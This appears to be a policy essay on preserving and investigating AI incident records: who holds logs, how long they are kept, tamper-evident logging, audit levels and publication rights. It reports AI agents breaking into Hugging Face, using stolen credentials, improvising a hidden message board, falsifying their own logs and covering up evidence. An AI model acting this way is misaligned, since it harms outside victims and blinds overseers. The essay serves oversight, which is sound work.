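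Keeping the model itself is just as important. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating harmful AI behaviour, points out that a bad action alone does not show a model knowingly acted against its developer. When researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. Testing such an explanation usually requires rerunning the model with something changed. OpenAI locked away the internal model behind most of the July attack, even from its own researchers. That is a sensible precaution and far better than deletion, but a custody agreement should say who can run such a model again, and under what supervision.

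Groups of agents are harder to document. Sidhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents' memory systems may not support tracing an incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose recording which agent asked another to act, and with what authority. This works when agents delegate through official channels. OpenAI's agents improvised their own message board, so only a record of everything they wrote to shared systems would have captured it.

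### How long to keep them

Storing transcripts is fairly cheap, but people to read them are scarce. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the OpenAI investigation ran to five million tokens, at about four bytes a token, the whole set would take up 26 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

A year is a reasonable minimum for keeping records of tests and of agents working inside the company. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident in August, so a 90-day limit could have destroyed the evidence. A longer period, such as the five years the EU's code requires for incident documentation, would help with incidents discovered late, but every extra year leaves more sensitive material for someone to steal. The developer can keep the hashes indefinitely. Once someone raises an alarm, nobody should delete the related records until the investigation ends.

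Customers' conversations need different treatment. Replacing names with codes is not enough, because Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover the sensitive information anyway. It is therefore easiest to start with test runs, which involve no customers. Their files still have to be sealed because they can contain personal data, as when Claude models read real people's details during Anthropic's tests. A developer could keep the contents of customers' conversations for a few weeks, and keep only those connected with an alarm for longer.

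### Who holds them

Parties other than the developer can also provide records of an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) compares what different parties can collect after the same incident. A firm that uses someone else's model has its prompts, customer history and tool logs, but not the model. A regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. There are four main candidates for full custody of a developer's own records.

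| Holder | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, under seal | Secrets stay in the building | It can still delete or delay |
| The cloud provider | It already runs the machines and has its own records of their use | It may own part of the developer, or be the developer |
| An auditor | It has the skill to read the records | It may depend on the developer for future work |
| A regulator | It can have legal powers and does not need the developer's business | It may have few staff and little technical skill |

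The objections to cloud providers and regulators apply to existing organizations. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, mentions Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Google trains its models on its own cloud. The paper also gives the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main technical body for AI, as $10 million.

Dividing custody avoids most of these weaknesses. The developer keeps the working copy, and a storage company with no stake in the developer keeps an encrypted second copy that the developer cannot delete. The regulator receives only the hashes and a numbered list of runs, which a small office can manage. Auditors hold nothing permanently but can read the records when the rules allow. Splitting the decryption key with the storage company and a court prevents the developer from blocking access.

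Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype of something similar. It encrypts the details of each action separately and derives each key from a master key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read only their details. In tests, mostly on artificial workloads, it added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action. It also publishes hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, for $2.30 per 100,000 actions. At that rate, publishing hashes for the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline would have cost about 40 cents.

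A blockchain is often unnecessary. The researchers say that internal storage nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's own audits, and that an agreed outside log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already trust the same auditor. They consider a public ledger useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone neutral, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had not. A more serious limitation is that, in their design, the operator holds the master key and decides which actions to disclose. This works only if the operator cooperates, so the key has to be split. The prototype also does not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder.

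### Logs that an AI system can reach

Unlike forklifts, some AI agents can edit their own logs, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs in July. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs have started covering up evidence of misbehaviour.

The computer that carries out the agent's commands should write the log from outside the agent's working environment and immediately send each entry to storage the agent has no password for. A separate network log provides a check. If a transcript shows a harmless command at 14:03 but the network log shows data going to an unknown server at the same time, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

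These measures can fail if an agent takes over the computer that does the recording. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nobody can then trust new entries, and that their system protects only the earlier ones. Sending copies elsewhere more often shortens the unprotected period. If hourly copies of the July message board had been held elsewhere, the investigators could have checked whether agents had edited it instead of judging how likely that was.

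### What opens the records

Preserving records and reading them should have different triggers, because preserving records costs little and doesn't intrude on anyone. Any serious alarm should stop deletion, whether it comes from a monitor, an employee or an outsider whose server is under attack.

In one draft plan for the first 72 hours after an AI incident, the developer spends the first six hours securing the logs, noting the model versions and restricting access to the evidence, without trying to explain what happened. The plan delays explanation because the developer reaches the evidence first and is also under the most pressure to settle on a convenient story. By the end of the first day, the developer writes a preliminary report that separates what it observed from what it inferred and ranks the competing explanations, and an outside evaluator gets secure access to check it. On the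 second day, experts assess the danger while officials decide whether to halt the model or warn others. Public communication follows on the third day.

The steps are in the right order, but the timetable is optimistic. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, so a plan that starts when the developer discovers the incident would have started late. The outside investigators then changed important findings after more than two weeks. Early preservation helps only if the records still exist when someone raises the alarm, and the standing copies are meant to keep them available until then.

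Opening the sealed copy needs a higher threshold. If the developer alone decides, it can avoid scrutiny by classing an incident as minor. If any alarm is enough, investigators will have too much to read. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and a full investigation of each would be impractical. A short list of triggers seems workable:

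- an agent gets into a system belonging to someone outside the test;
- an agent tampers with its own records or with a monitor;
- the regulator's list contains a run that is missing from the archive;
- a victim shows credible evidence that the developer's system attacked it.

The victim's right to ask matters because the developer may not know about the attack. Someone also needs the legal power to compel access. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to control AI agents, notes that the EU's scientific panel can raise concerns about a model but cannot itself compel access. It also cites a recommendation from The Future Society, a nonprofit, for a statutory right of access to incident data. Without such a right, the developer can end a custody agreement by declining to renew it.

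### What a random check can find

A custodian could also open some records at random without waiting for an alarm, but this would probably find few incidents. Anthropic's July search of 141,006 test runs found incidents in six of them.

Suppose the custodian reads 3,000 of those runs, chosen at random. Each of the six has a 3,000 in 141,006 chance of being picked, or about 2.1%. The chance of missing all six is about 0.979^6, or 88%, which leaves a 12% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the custodian would have to read about 55,000 runs, nearly 40% of the total. Even then, it would have only about a 13% chance of finding all three incidents, because four of the six runs belonged to the same incident, leaving one run for each of the other two.

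The same 3,000 runs are a much better test of whether the archive is complete. The custodian picks them from a list the developer did not write, such as the cloud provider's record of jobs, and asks for each transcript. If it receives all 3,000, it can be 95% confident, the usual standard, that at most about 0.1% of the runs, or roughly 140, are missing.

But 140 runs could easily include six embarrassing ones, and a developer that deleted only those six would have the same 88% chance of going undetected. Checking the whole list solves this problem, because a computer can match 141,006 run numbers and hashes in moments and detect even one missing run. Reviewers can then use the random sample for checks that need a closer look, such as whether transcripts stop early or leave out actions that appear in the network log. An outside list of runs might also have exposed the set of transcripts that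 Anthropic's first search overlooked.

Finding rare incidents takes a targeted search. If network logs showed that 2,000 of the runs had contacted an address outside the test, and all six incidents were among them, the custodian could read those 2,000 instead of all 55,000. The METR and Redwood investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits on some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, reading 2,000 runs would cost roughly $600,000, and reading 55,000 would cost about $17 million. Ordinary runs should cost much less to read, because the investigation's transcripts were exceptionally long and its credits also paid for experiments, but the full search would still cost more than 27 times as much as the targeted one.

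A filter misses incidents its designer did not think to look for. Reports from victims, and from services such as PyPI that remove malicious files, can reveal these incidents.

### Reading millions of words with unreliable tools

Investigators have to use AI models for most of this reading. The models that Wijk and colleagues used produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an episode in which an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face, but did not make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators had another model review the episode, it suggested that the third model might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the plan.

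Structured records need less interpretation. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, searching structured records for actions that a safeguard had checked returned only relevant results, while only about 1 in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant. The tests used artificial data, and real logs are messier.

Investigators can also measure how often their tools fail by planting, say, 20 invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the model reports. If it reports 15, it probably misses a good share of the real incidents too, and perhaps a larger share, because real incidents may be harder to recognise. Using models from two developers would also help, particularly when one developer's model is under investigation.

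The logs are dangerous to handle because they contain working attacks and live passwords. Commercial models may refuse to read them, as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models often did for Hugging Face, according to Fortune. The METR and Redwood investigators had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them its model without the hacking filters. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An investigation should not depend on this kind of generosity from the operator. A custody agreement could guarantee a suitable model and enough computing power in advance, and a common fund could pay for both.

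### Who investigates, and what they may conclude

METR proposed its own terms for investigations on 28 July, a month before its staff published their findings on OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst incidents, or at least review it in depth. The researchers would establish what the agents did, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The researchers would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

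To investigate an incident, METR wants researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that researchers could first publish the basic facts from a narrower one.

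OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues transcripts and let them talk to nine researchers, but did not give them the main model. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. Their published work is close to METR's narrower first investigation. The investigation of the cause, which METR considers essential, would still have to follow.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance to show how the firmness of a conclusion depends on access. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because many of the details are rightly confidential and need experts to interpret them, and because companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves. Some of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have a stake in the idea.

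| Level | What the auditor gets | Time and rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test access to the model, company statements, some interviews | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents | Months, $1 million or more | Lasting concealment and anything outside the samples |
| 3 | All models, systems and safety-related messages | Years, several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
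| 4 | Tamper-evident logs throughout, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

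For incident reports, the important difference is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so it cannot rule out that the developer withheld important transcripts. Outside custody would provide some of the missing assurance for one kind of record, without opening the whole company to inspection. It could also start before companies reach level 4, because lodging a daily hash of the test transcripts requires very little, while level 4 requires mathematically verified logging tools across a company's entire infrastructure.

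### Who may publish

OpenAI kept more control over publication than over any other part of the August investigation. The investigators' private report to the company included over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

Delangue proposed publishing everything, which would let anyone check the investigators' work, including people with no connection to OpenAI. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that credentials and details of exploitable flaws might have to be removed first, but that researchers could study the agents' behaviour without them. Removing them reliably from transcripts of several million tokens takes a lot of work, and one missed password could enable another break-in.

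According to *The Law of Stop*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. This would prevent a company from hiding an unwelcome finding, but evaluators who work with its staff every day may come to share their point of view.

A workable compromise would let the investigators decide what to publish. The developer could ask for cuts only to protect trade secrets, personal data or people who might be attacked, and the regulator would settle disputes within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. The report would mark and explain every cut, and the regulator would keep the full version. Vetted researchers could study the traces in a secure environment, and the developer could release cleaned extracts to everyone else.

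### What developers object to

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the industry's position on outside testing of models, and most of it applies to custody too. It says that outsiders can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it, should receive only the minimum information necessary, and must first show that they can protect that information. It also says that few organisations can do this work well.

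The concern about security is justified. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A custodian that stores only encrypted files is a less useful target, and investigators can read the files on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI. The model's weights can stay at the company. Brundage and colleagues describe a method that protects both the model and the outsider's tests, but its trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute has so far covered only small systems. For now, investigators who want to rerun a frontier model will have to use the developer's machines and place some trust in its staff.

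It is fair to limit investigators to reading the "minimum necessary" records, but the developer should preserve more than that, because nobody knows at the start which records will matter. The gaps in OpenAI's first selection of transcripts showed this.

Developers also worry about paperwork. Gailmard and colleagues, who favour incident reporting, agree that broad or vague duties can discourage participation or overwhelm the system with poor reports. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events. Custody largely avoids this problem, since a preserved log creates no work for a regulator until someone has a reason to open it. It also makes the shortage of qualified investigators less damaging, because they can still read the log a year later.

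The hardest objection to answer is that scrutiny may make companies and their staff less open, as Wijk and colleagues feared their own report might. A legal duty on every developer would at least remove the penalty for volunteering information. But engineers who expect a regulator to read their messages could still discuss an alert by phone instead. Protecting staff messages as aviation protects cockpit recordings would reduce the temptation, but those messages are also the best evidence of who knew what, so courts should still be able to demand them.
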